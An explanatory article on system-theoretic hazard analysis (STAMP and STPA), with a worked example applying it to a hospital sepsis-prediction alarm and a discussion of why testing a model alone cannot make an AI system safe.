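# System-theoretic hazard analysis of machine-learning systems

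## What is system-theoretic hazard analysis?

System-theoretic hazard analysis is a way of working out how a system could cause serious harm, so that its designers and operators can prevent it. It treats an accident as a failure to keep the whole system within safe limits. The system includes machines and software, the people who run them and the organisations that oversee them. An accident can happen even when no part has broken. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the approach for aircraft, spacecraft and other software-controlled systems. Since about 2020, researchers have adapted it to systems that contain machine learning.

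The approach consists of a theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and methods based on it. The main method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers use to look for hazards in a system before an accident happens.

All hazard analysis exists because learning from accidents is expensive. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson calls waiting for a crash and then correcting the design "fly-fix-fly", and points out that a spacecraft that may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build can be lost in minutes. An analyst tries to find the dangerous conditions in a design before the system is built.

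### The older methods

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) dates from the same era. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates both methods with an example in which moisture gets into a pressurised tank and corrodes it, the metal weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment.

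An analyst who builds a fault tree begins at the end, with "the tank bursts", and reasons backward. The metal must be weak and the pressure must be high enough to burst it, so the two conditions meet in an AND gate. If moisture could enter through either of two seals, those two events meet in an OR gate. The analyst continues down to basic events, mostly failures of single components, and can then attach probabilities. For independent events A and B the rules are:

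- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The AND rule explains why engineers like to duplicate components. If a relief valve sticks once in a thousand demands, two independent valves will both stick once in a million. Both sticking is much more likely if one careless maintenance crew services both valves, because the failures are no longer independent.

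An analyst who uses FMEA works in the opposite direction, starting from a list of components, here perhaps the tank wall, the relief valve and the pressure gauge. For each component, the analyst writes down how it can fail and follows the effects forward. Ericson (1999), in a set of slides on fault trees, describes FMEA as "bottom up single thread analysis".

Both methods have long been used in high-hazard industries. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years after an early calculation gave a mission an unacceptably low probability of success. It came to value fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

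Both methods use decomposition, in which the analyst takes the system apart, studies the pieces and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst can examine interactions two at a time. They accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems of the past.

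### Why software strained them

Computers do not wear out as valves and bearings do, but they can cause an accident by executing their instructions perfectly. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), retells a case that Trevor Kletz described in 1982, from a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into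 the atmosphere.

Every part of that plant met its specification. On the usual account, the same was true of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed during its descent to Mars. Its legs had sensors to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut off the descent engines. The legs shook as they unfolded, which was normal, and the sensors produced a brief signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

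The conclusion that nothing failed depends on the engineering definition of failure, which is a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. One could still call the requirements faulty, and Leveson would agree, since she attributes most software-related losses to errors in requirements. The distinction matters because the standard remedies for failure don't correct a wrong requirement. A second computer running the same program would have shut down the lander's engines at the same moment. Redundancy can also add problems. Leveson reports that in flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy.

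Ericson lists among the strengths of fault trees that they combine hardware, software, the environment and human interaction. Leveson objects that many real trees show the software as a single, uninformative box marked "Software Fails". Both can be right. An analyst could have added a branch for a false touchdown signal to the lander's fault tree, but only after thinking of the interaction between the legs and the software, and a search for broken parts gives little reason to think of it. Ericson also considers it a misconception that fault tree analysis is a hazard analysis. He classes it as a search for root causes, so some of the disagreement is about using fault trees for a purpose their specialists did not claim.

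### Accidents as inadequate control

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, one that arises when components interact and that no component has by itself. In Leveson's example, an engineer can examine a valve alone and estimate its reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But the engineer cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what happens there when it opens. A system of any size can therefore have one property without the other. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood, and a machine that often breaks down can be safe if it always fails into a harmless state.

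The second move is to replace the event with the constraint as the basic unit of explanation. Leveson argues that a chain of events depends too much on the subjective choices of whoever draws it up. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo had typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected another beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed "R", including the pilot's haste, a chart that disagreed with the computer's database, and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each explanation fits the events, so an investigator who picks one has largely decided whom to blame.

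An investigator who thinks in terms of constraints asks what condition the system had to maintain and why nothing maintained it. At the English reactor, water had to flow into the condenser whenever catalyst began to flow into the reactor, so the program had to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. STAMP describes an accident as the result of inadequate control, meaning that the design, the operators or the organisations around them did not enforce such a constraint. Control here includes interlocks and backup parts, maintenance procedures, training, regulation, insurance and the courts. STAMP still covers component failures, as one of the things that a system has to control.

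Leveson proposed STAMP as a hypothesis about how best to analyse accidents, and Leveson and Thomas describe it as a set of assumptions that includes the older chain-of-failures model as a special case. The theory is so broad that analysts can redescribe almost any accident as a lapse of control, which means no single accident is likely to refute it. The case for STAMP therefore depends on whether analysts who use it find dangers that others miss.

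### The basic terms

The automatic doors of a train, an example from *Engineering a Safer World*, are enough to show the vocabulary at work.

| Term | Meaning | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable | A passenger dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | A system state that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss | The doors are open while the train is moving |
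| Safety constraint | A condition the system must satisfy so that a hazard does not arise | The doors must not open unless the train has stopped in line with a platform |
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints | The door program, and above it the driver |
| Control action | A command from the controller to the process | "Open", "close" |
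| Feedback | Information that reaches the controller about the state of the process | Readings of speed, position and whether the doors are shut |
| Process model | What the controller takes to be the state and behaviour of the process | "The train has stopped at a platform" |

A hazard does not always lead to a loss. A train can run with its doors open and hurt nobody if the carriage is empty. The definition refers to worst-case conditions because designers have some control over the doors but little over where passengers stand. A hazard is also distinct from its causes, so a broken speed sensor is not a hazard in this vocabulary. It is a fault in one component and one of many possible causes of the same dangerous state.

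Constraints can conflict. The train's doors must also open anywhere in an emergency so that people can get out, which contradicts the constraint in the table. To resolve the conflict, the designers must decide how the system will recognise an emergency and who may declare one.

Analysts draw the controllers of a system as a hierarchy called the control structure. The door program controls the doors, the driver supervises the program, the railway company supervises the driver, and a regulator supervises the company. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. An arrow shows only that a channel for a command or report exists, so the command may be ignored and the report may be false.

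### Four conditions of control

Leveson takes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics who wrote in the 1950s, four conditions that a controller needs in order to control anything. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives them short names:

1. Goal: the controller has something to achieve or maintain, such as keeping the doors shut between stations.
2. Action: the controller can affect the state of the process, as the door program can by driving the door motors.
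3. Observability: the controller can find out what state the process is in.
4. Model: the controller has, or contains, a model of the process.

A controller's model of the process may have only one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or a great many, as in air traffic control. It must always contain the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships between variables that the controller must maintain. A human controller's model is called a mental model.

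Thomas attributes accidents to the failure of one or more of these conditions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve, which was in the wrong position, so the observability condition was not met. Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* analyzes a landing at Warsaw in the same way. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, unless it had evidence that the plane was on the ground. Because the wheels skimmed over water on the runway, the software did not get that evidence. The pilots knew they had landed, but the software's process model still represented the plane as airborne, so their command to reverse thrust had no effect. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

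People who supervise automation also need a model of the automation itself. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner's thrust reversers stayed shut for a similar reason. The crew expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

### From STAMP to STPA and CAST

Leveson came to this work from computer science, the field of her 1980 doctorate. She studied the collision-avoidance system used on airliners and the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Her 2004 paper introduced STAMP, and her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, explained the theory and its methods at book length. In March 2018, she and John Thomas published the *STPA Handbook*, a guide for engineers working on real projects.

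STPA and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) apply the same theory, but STPA is used before an accident and CAST after one. In STPA's four steps, the analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how they could come about. The analysis can start before a detailed design exists because it needs only a rough control structure at first.

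CAST is for investigating a loss that has already happened. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) summarises a CAST analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor were warming it with ethylbenzene, and they kept adding heat when it was already too hot. The analysis looks beyond operator error to what the operators knew. They had no training in starting up the plant and no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and, like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

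### Written software and learned components

The programs described so far are written software, meaning that a person wrote each rule. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead. Suppose the railway wants its doors to stay open while someone stands in the doorway. A programmer could write a rule that keeps the doors open whenever an object interrupts a beam of light across the doorway. For a learned component, the developers would collect thousands of camera images and label each one "clear" or "blocked". They would then run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the component's answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing down what a person in a doorway looks like.

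Leveson notes that in hand-written software, the process model may be stored in the variables that the program uses to choose its control actions. An engineer can look up the variable for "doorway blocked" and trace what sets it. This is not always easy, because, as Leveson warned in 2004, people often build software too complex for anyone to predict in all conditions. In the learned component, whatever corresponds to "a person is there" is spread across internal numbers that have no such names.

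The idea of failure also changes. *Engineering a Safer World* defines failure in terms of requirements, so there can be no failure without a stated or assumed requirement. Developers of a learned component do set requirements, but often as a score, such as classifying 99.9 per cent of test images correctly. A component can reach that score and still miss a child in a dark coat on an unlit platform, and the score alone does not determine whether the component has failed.

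## How is the analysis done on a machine-learning system, step by step?

An analyst can apply the same four steps of STPA to a machine-learning system as to an aircraft or a chemical plant. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies them to a model intended to warn hospital staff of late-onset sepsis in very premature babies.

Late-onset sepsis is an infection that a newborn catches from its surroundings after the first week of life. It can damage the brain and lungs and cause several organs to fail. Even with proactive treatment in high-income countries, 39 per cent of neonatal sepsis cases end in significant disability or death. Clinicians struggle to diagnose it in time because its signs resemble those of other conditions and a blood culture, the laboratory test for it, often turns positive only after the disease has advanced. They therefore often give antibiotics,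 which have harmful side effects, on suspicion.

The model, under development at a hospital in the Netherlands, estimates the likelihood of sepsis before a clinician suspects it, so that staff can test and treat sooner. Rismani and colleagues describe it as a linear regression algorithm, which in essence multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues built it using routinely collected data and judged its clinical impact by simulating its use on past records (*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, 2023). At the time of the analysis, the model ran in shadow mode, making predictions that clinicians did not use, so the analysis of clinical use concerns a planned alarm.

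The losses, the original hazards and most of the control actions in the example come from Rismani and colleagues. They summarise the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in groups, and their guideline does not cover writing requirements. The fully written entries, the requirements and the alarm statistics in the example are illustrative additions.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

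Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with the stakeholders, find out what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. For the sepsis alarm, the stakeholders are the infants, their parents, physicians and nurses, the hospital's management, and the research and development team. Rismani and colleagues arrive at five losses:

- L1: loss of life or injury to an infant
- L2: loss of time
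- L3: loss of reputation or credibility for the clinicians and the hospital
- L4: loss of patient privacy
- L5: loss of quality, in the care or in the technology

A loss should not name a component or a cause. The list leaves out "The model misses a case" because that is only one of many possible causes of L1.

The analyst then decides where the system ends. The most useful boundary includes the parts that the designers have some control over, since a hazard should be something they can prevent. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, one around data collection and processing, one around model development and evaluation, and one around clinical use. Hazards in the data work include a training dataset with wrong labels and a dataset with measurements that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Hazards in development include a model whose output nobody can interpret.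 The three hazards in clinical use are that the physician misunderstands the model's output, that the physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, and that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late.

All three clinical hazards name the physician, although Leveson and Thomas advise that a hazard should describe a state of the whole system and leave the causes for later. The wording has consequences. If the physician diagnoses sepsis in time but the pharmacy sends the drug hours late, the infant is in the same danger, yet none of the three hazards has occurred. An illustrative version that follows the advice would be:

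- H-1: An infant with sepsis goes without treatment for longer than T hours. [L1, L3, L5]
- H-2: An infant without sepsis receives antibiotics. [L1, L3, L5]

The brackets show which losses each hazard can lead to. Rismani and colleagues gave these links for late diagnosis and misdiagnosis. T is a limit that clinical experts would have to set. The physician's misunderstanding is no longer on the list because step 4 treats it as a cause.

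To obtain safety constraints, the analyst inverts each hazard, so that the condition to avoid becomes a condition to enforce:

- SC-1: An infant with sepsis must receive treatment within T hours. [H-1]
- SC-2: An infant without sepsis must not receive antibiotics. [H-2]

A constraint can also limit the damage once a hazard has occurred. Leveson and Thomas write these in the form "if the hazard occurs, then" followed by what must happen to prevent or reduce the loss:

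- SC-3: If an infant without sepsis receives antibiotics, the unit must detect this and stop the treatment. [H-2]

None of the constraints includes a model or an alarm, because constraints should not specify a solution. A hospital might satisfy SC-1 better by hiring nurses than by installing software.

Inverting a hazard is almost mechanical, but here it exposes a conflict between SC-1 and SC-2. Early in an infection nobody can be sure which infants have sepsis, so a unit that treats every suspected case will violate SC-2, and one that waits for proof will violate SC-1. SC-3 eases the conflict because clinicians can start treatment on suspicion and stop it when they have evidence against sepsis. Whether or not anyone has discussed it, a data scientist makes the same trade-off when setting the alarm threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the alarm sounds.

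### Step 2: the control structure

Rismani and colleagues drew a separate control structure for each of the three boundaries. The table combines them into a single structure that runs from the hospital's management and the data to the infant. The feedback column and the entries in italics are illustrative.

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hospital management* | *Clinician* | *Set the policy for responding to alarms* | Incident reports, audits |
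| Data team | Training dataset | Select records and variables, label each infant as a sepsis case or a control, balance the dataset | Summary statistics, checks of the labels |
| Model developers | Model | Select the model, tune its settings, simulate its use over time, *set the alarm threshold* | Scores on test data, simulation results |
| Alarm | Clinician | Signal a high risk | The clinician's response |
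| Clinician | Laboratory | Order a blood culture | Test result |
| Clinician | Infant | Diagnose, prescribe | Vital signs, visible signs of illness |

To keep the clinical diagram simple, Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents. A fuller analysis would have to include them, since a nurse may well be the first person to hear the alarm.

The clinical diagram has two versions because the hospital's rules determine whether the alarm counts as a controller. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the alarm is above them and its signal is a control action. Picking the wrong version should make little difference, according to Leveson and Thomas. The analyst still considers a missing or late alarm, in step 3 if it is drawn as a control action or in step 4 if it is drawn as feedback.

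To find gaps in the feedback, the analyst can list each controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to meet them, and where that information will come from. For example, a clinician responsible for ordering a blood culture when an infant may have sepsis needs to know the infant's condition, whether a test is already under way, and whether the alarm is working. Vital signs and laboratory records cover the first two, but nothing in the table covers the state of the alarm. A silent alarm can mean that the risk is low or that the model has stopped receiving data, and the clinician cannot tell which. Rismani and colleagues describe a closely related danger, in which a physician assumes that the risk is low because no alert has come. To close the gap, the analyst adds an arrow to the diagram for a display that shows when the model last assessed the infant.

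### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each control action in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not give the control action.
2. The controller gives it. This includes giving too much, too little or the wrong kind.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
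4. The control action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the alarm. For the blood culture, a physician may fail to order the test when the infant needs it, order it unnecessarily, or order it too late or too early. With example contexts added, the entries could read as follows.

| Type | Clinician orders a blood test |
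|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The clinician does not order a blood culture when the infant has early sepsis. [H-1] |
| Provided | UCA-2: The clinician orders a blood culture when the infant has neither signs of sepsis nor a raised risk of it. [H-3] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The clinician orders a blood culture too late, when sepsis began so long ago that treatment cannot start within T hours. [H-1] |
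| | UCA-4: The clinician orders a blood culture too early, when the infant has sepsis but the test cannot yet detect it. [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because an order is a single command with no duration |

UCA-4 is dangerous because the test would come back negative, which could reassure everyone. The last row would have an entry for the control action "prescribe", because a course of antibiotics can stop too soon or go on too long.

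A properly written entry has five parts. In UCA-1 the source is "the clinician", the type is "does not order", the control action is "a blood culture", the context is "when the infant has early sepsis", and the link is H-1. The context is the most important part, because a control action that was unsafe in every context would not be in the design. The context must describe what is actually true. "The clinician does not order a test when she believes the alarm is false" is badly written, because her belief is a cause and belongs in step 4. "The clinician does not order a test, and the infant dies" is also badly written, because it gives an outcome instead of a context.

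UCA-2 carries a link to H-3, a hazard that did not exist at the end of step 1. An unnecessary test need not lead to antibiotics, but it takes blood from a very small infant and uses up staff time. When an unsafe control action matches no hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise the analyst to go back and consider whether one is missing. The illustrative list then gains a third entry:

- H-3: An infant undergoes an invasive test that it does not need. [L1, L2]

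The original analysis has a similar gap. Rismani and colleagues connect unnecessary testing with lost time in their loss scenarios, but none of their three clinical hazards describes it directly.

UCA-1 stays on the list even if a good nurse would probably notice that the infant was getting worse. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst does not remove an entry just because a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four types provably cover every unsafe control action. Their claim applies only to the types, so an analyst who knows little about neonatal care can fill in all four rows and still miss the contexts that matter.

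The alarm has unsafe control actions of its own. It can fail to sound when the risk is high, sound when the risk is not high, sound late, or sound too often. Sounding too often belongs in the "provided" category, where Thomas includes repetitive commands. It differs from the other three because each alarm may be harmless alone, but the danger builds up over many shifts.

Each unsafe control action can be inverted into a constraint on its controller, just as a hazard can. UCA-1 becomes "the clinician must order a blood culture when the infant has early sepsis". Clinicians cannot follow this as an instruction, because nobody at the bedside can see that an infant has early sepsis. Thomas's sentence patterns for operators' procedures, such as "shall provide" a command within a certain time of an event, need a condition that the operator can observe. On the ward, such a procedure could be "the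 clinician must examine the infant within 15 minutes of an alarm". Staff can follow that rule, but it protects the infant only if the alarm sounds when it should and the clinician still takes it seriously.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is poor, it receives an unsafe instruction from another controller, or its process model does not match reality. Wrong, late or missing feedback often causes a faulty process model. The analyst also needs scenarios in which the control action was right but had no effect, as when a clinician orders a blood culture and the sample gets lost on the way to the laboratory.

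A scenario has to show how factors such as "bad data" and "alarm fatigue" combine to lead to the missing blood culture in UCA-1, not just list them.

One such scenario begins in the data. Suppose that clinicians measure an infant's temperature more often when they suspect sepsis, and that the training data include the number of measurements. The model will learn that frequent measurement goes with sepsis. On the ward, it will assign a low risk to an infant in the early hours of an infection, because nobody has yet suspected sepsis and started measuring more often. No alarm sounds, so the clinician assumes the infant is well and nobody orders a test. Rismani and colleagues list this kind of contamination among their data hazards, though the temperature example is invented. They say it could happen because the data team did not consult physicians about which data to collect and how to process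 them. The model could still score well on past records, because the number of measurements in those records also reflects clinicians' suspicions.

In another scenario, the developers tune the model for overall accuracy at the expense of early detection. If 2 per cent of the model's assessments concern an infant with sepsis, a model that never sounded the alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time. Few developers would accept such a model, but tuning for accuracy alone will push towards one, and the clinician will get no warning about some of the infants who need a test.

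In a third scenario, the alarm sounds for an infant with sepsis, but the clinician assumes it is another false alarm and orders nothing. Rismani and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and say it arises when frequent false or low-value alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable them. Even a respectable model can cause it, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose the model makes 1,000 assessments, of which 20 (2 per cent) concern an infant with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases for which it raises an alarm, is 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of other cases for which it raises no alarm, is 90 per cent.

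| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16 are right, or about 14 per cent. The general formula, with p for the share of assessments that concern an infant with sepsis, is:

share of alarms that are right = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

When p is 0.02, this gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are so many more healthy infants that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the rest.

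An accuracy test of the model would not reveal the problem. The model is right in 898 of the 1,000 assessments, an accuracy of about 90 per cent. On a balanced test set of 500 sepsis cases and 500 others, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and the developers could conclude that nearly nine alarms in ten are right. On the ward, the staff might come to act on only half of the alarms, so that only 8 of the 20 infants with sepsis would get a test because of the alarm. The system would then catch 40 per cent of cases, but the developers could repeat their test every week without seeing any change, because the model would still detect 80 per cent.

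These figures are not unusually bad. *Continuous prediction and clinical alarm management of late-onset sepsis*, which describes a different model for the same disease, reports a sensitivity of 71.6 per cent, with 9.9 per cent of alarms correct and an average of 1.15 alarms per patient per day. A ward of 20 infants would get about 23 alarms a day, about two of them correct.

Staff may still respond to the alarms even though most are false. An alarm raises the probability of sepsis from 2 per cent to 14 per cent, and sepsis is dangerous enough that this may justify checking the infant. Whether staff keep responding depends largely on how much work each alarm causes. Shadow mode lets the developers count true and false alarms, but it cannot show whether staff would tire of them, because staff do not receive them.

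The developers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Suppose this increases the specificity to 98 per cent and lowers the sensitivity to 60 per cent. The model would then give about 20 false alarms instead of 98, and 38 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 8 infants instead of 4. This trade-off is the conflict between SC-1 and SC-2.

The hospital's policy can also lead to the missing test. For example, a written procedure that predates the alarm might require staff to order a blood culture when they see signs of sepsis, but the alarm is meant to warn them before those signs appear. A junior clinician on a night shift who hears the alarm and finds an infant who looks well would be following the procedure by doing nothing. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case in aviation, in which a crew leaves a faulty brake computer on because the operating procedures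 do not require them to switch it off.

### From scenarios to requirements

Finally, the analyst writes requirements that would prevent each scenario or limit its effects. In the examples below, letters stand for values that clinicians and developers would have to agree on.

| Origin of the scenario | Requirement | Who must meet it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data must not include measurements that clinicians take because they suspect sepsis. | Data team | Clinicians review every variable. |
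| Model | The model must detect at least X per cent of sepsis cases at least Y hours before clinicians suspected them. | Model developers | Developers simulate its use on past records. |
| Clinician | The alarm must give no more than N false alarms per shift, and the developers must receive a record of how staff respond to each alarm. | Model developers and hospital management | Developers count alarms in shadow mode, and the hospital audits responses after launch. |
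| Hospital policy | A clinician must examine the infant within 15 minutes of an alarm, and may order a blood culture without visible signs of sepsis. | Hospital management | The hospital runs drills, including at night. |

Only the early-detection requirement can be tested on the model alone, and it concerns timing, which an overall accuracy score does not measure. The requirement to record responses also changes the control structure. In step 2, the developers received only test scores and simulation results, so they could not find out that clinicians had begun to ignore the alarm.

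There may be no threshold that satisfies both the detection requirement and the limit on false alarms. The hospital would then have to improve the model, reduce the work of responding to each alarm (perhaps by having a nurse do a quick check before anyone draws blood), or decide not to use the alarm.

Each requirement can be traced back to a loss. The limit on false alarms, for example, traces back to the clinician who ignores an alarm, then to UCA-1, H-1 and L1. When something changes, the analyst can use these links to find which parts of the analysis to revisit. If the hospital moved the alarm to a ward where only 1 per cent of assessments concerned an infant with sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones in 1,000 assessments. Only about 7 per cent of alarms would be right, so the analyst would know to revisit the scenario in which clinicians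 ignore them.

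## Why is it not enough to test the model?

The developers of the sepsis alarm could have tested their model every week and seen the same score even as ward staff stopped responding to half of its alarms. Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the sepsis analysis, argues more generally in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe.

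### Dobbe's argument

An AI system, as Dobbe defines it, consists of technical artefacts, people and institutions. He does not number the steps of his argument, but a reconstruction would run as follows:

1. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and institutions.
2. Technical work on a model changes only the model: its objective, its inputs, its data and its parameters.
3. A good model can be part of an unsafe system, and a poor model can be part of a safe one.
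4. So no fact about the model alone settles whether the system is safe.
5. The rest depends on how people use the model, whom it affects, and which rules and organisations surround it.
6. Therefore a hazard analysis must cover the context of use, the people affected and the institutions, as well as the model.

Step 1 is Leveson's point that safety is emergent. Step 3 is an empirical claim, so it needs cases to support it. A reader could accept all the earlier steps and still reject step 5, for example by thinking that what happens on the ward matters but what happens in the ministry of health does not.

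The argument is part of a longer reading of *Engineering a Safer World*, in which Dobbe draws seven lessons from the book and states what each implies for AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe concludes for AI systems |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Look for hazards in the whole system. |
| Chains of events cannot adequately describe accidents. | State constraints on people and organisations as well as machines. |
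| There may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis. | Write down each controller's goal, actions, feedback and process model. |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. | Change the environment, and keep the mental models of designers, operators and affected people in line. |
| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. | Include the software, and the organisations it depends on, in the analysis. |
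| Systems tend to move towards higher risk. | Set up audits, investigations and reporting systems. |
| Blame is the enemy of safety. | Build an organisation in which people can report problems and learn from them. |

The lessons about reliability and probability bear most directly on testing.

### Accurate models in unsafe systems

Health systems in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra care to people with complex needs and have limited places. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a Black patient was less likely to get a place than a white patient with the same medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this to unequal access to health care.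 White people are more likely to seek treatment, so their care costs more than that of equally sick members of racial minorities.

The algorithm was good at the task its developers had set, which was predicting costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that it did this equally well for Black and white patients. But even a perfect prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment, will cost $6,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly has zero error, but if the programme only takes patients above $8,000, it turns the second patient away.

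*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, however, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes the researchers' warning that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

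Predictive policing, which uses machine learning to predict where crime is likely to happen, shows how a system can also spoil the data that developers use for testing. Developers may try to make such a system fair by measuring and reducing bias in the model's outputs. Dobbe objects that officers still decide whom to arrest, and will make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already watch heavily. Those arrests then go into the data for the next model.

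Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime, that each patrol makes one arrest a month wherever it goes, and that the police send 60 patrols to A and 40 to B. They will record 60 arrests a month in A and 40 in B, and a model that learns from these records will predict more crime in A. If the police respond by moving ten patrols from B to A, they will record 70 arrests in A and 30 in B, and the next model will learn an even larger difference. At each stage the model matches the latest records, so testing it against those records does not reveal the error. Dobbe proposes drawing the system boundary around the police practices that produce the data and use the predictions. He describes the mechanism but does not measure its strength in any particular police force.

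Both cases show that reliability is not sufficient for safety, but neither shows that it is unnecessary. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives AI weather forecasts in aviation as an example of a model that need not be reliable for the system to be safe. A wrong forecast may cost money, but it seldom endangers a flight, because live measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. However, the forecast can be unreliable only because the measurements and the pilots are reliable enough, so the designers have moved the demand for reliability to another part of the system rather than removed it.

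### Accidents that the model does not explain

Much technical research on AI accidents starts from the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five technical problems that researchers could begin experimenting on. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three of the five problems to real events, including two fatal crashes of automated cars, a Netflix contest and a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson.

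Netflix ran a contest, the Netflix Prize, to make its film recommendations more accurate. The contest exposed private records of what subscribers watched, and some subscribers sued. A more accurate recommender would not have prevented this harm, since the company caused it while making the recommender more accurate. Raji and Dobbe use the case to question whether an accident should be defined by what the designer intended. A company may choose a design knowing that it will harm others, and then the harm is not unexpected.

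The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in the Watson adviser. Health privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the adviser relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe illustrate the weakness with a cancer drug that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. No physician trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the programme closed.

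The Watson case supports Dobbe less clearly than the Netflix case does. One could call it a plain failure of the model, which learned from the wrong material and adapted too slowly. Raji and Dobbe would answer that privacy law explains why it had that material, and that nobody can see this by looking at the model. The authors also picked all these cases to make a point, so the cases show that such accidents happen, but not what share of AI accidents have causes outside the model.

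### The same thesis in 2025 and 2026

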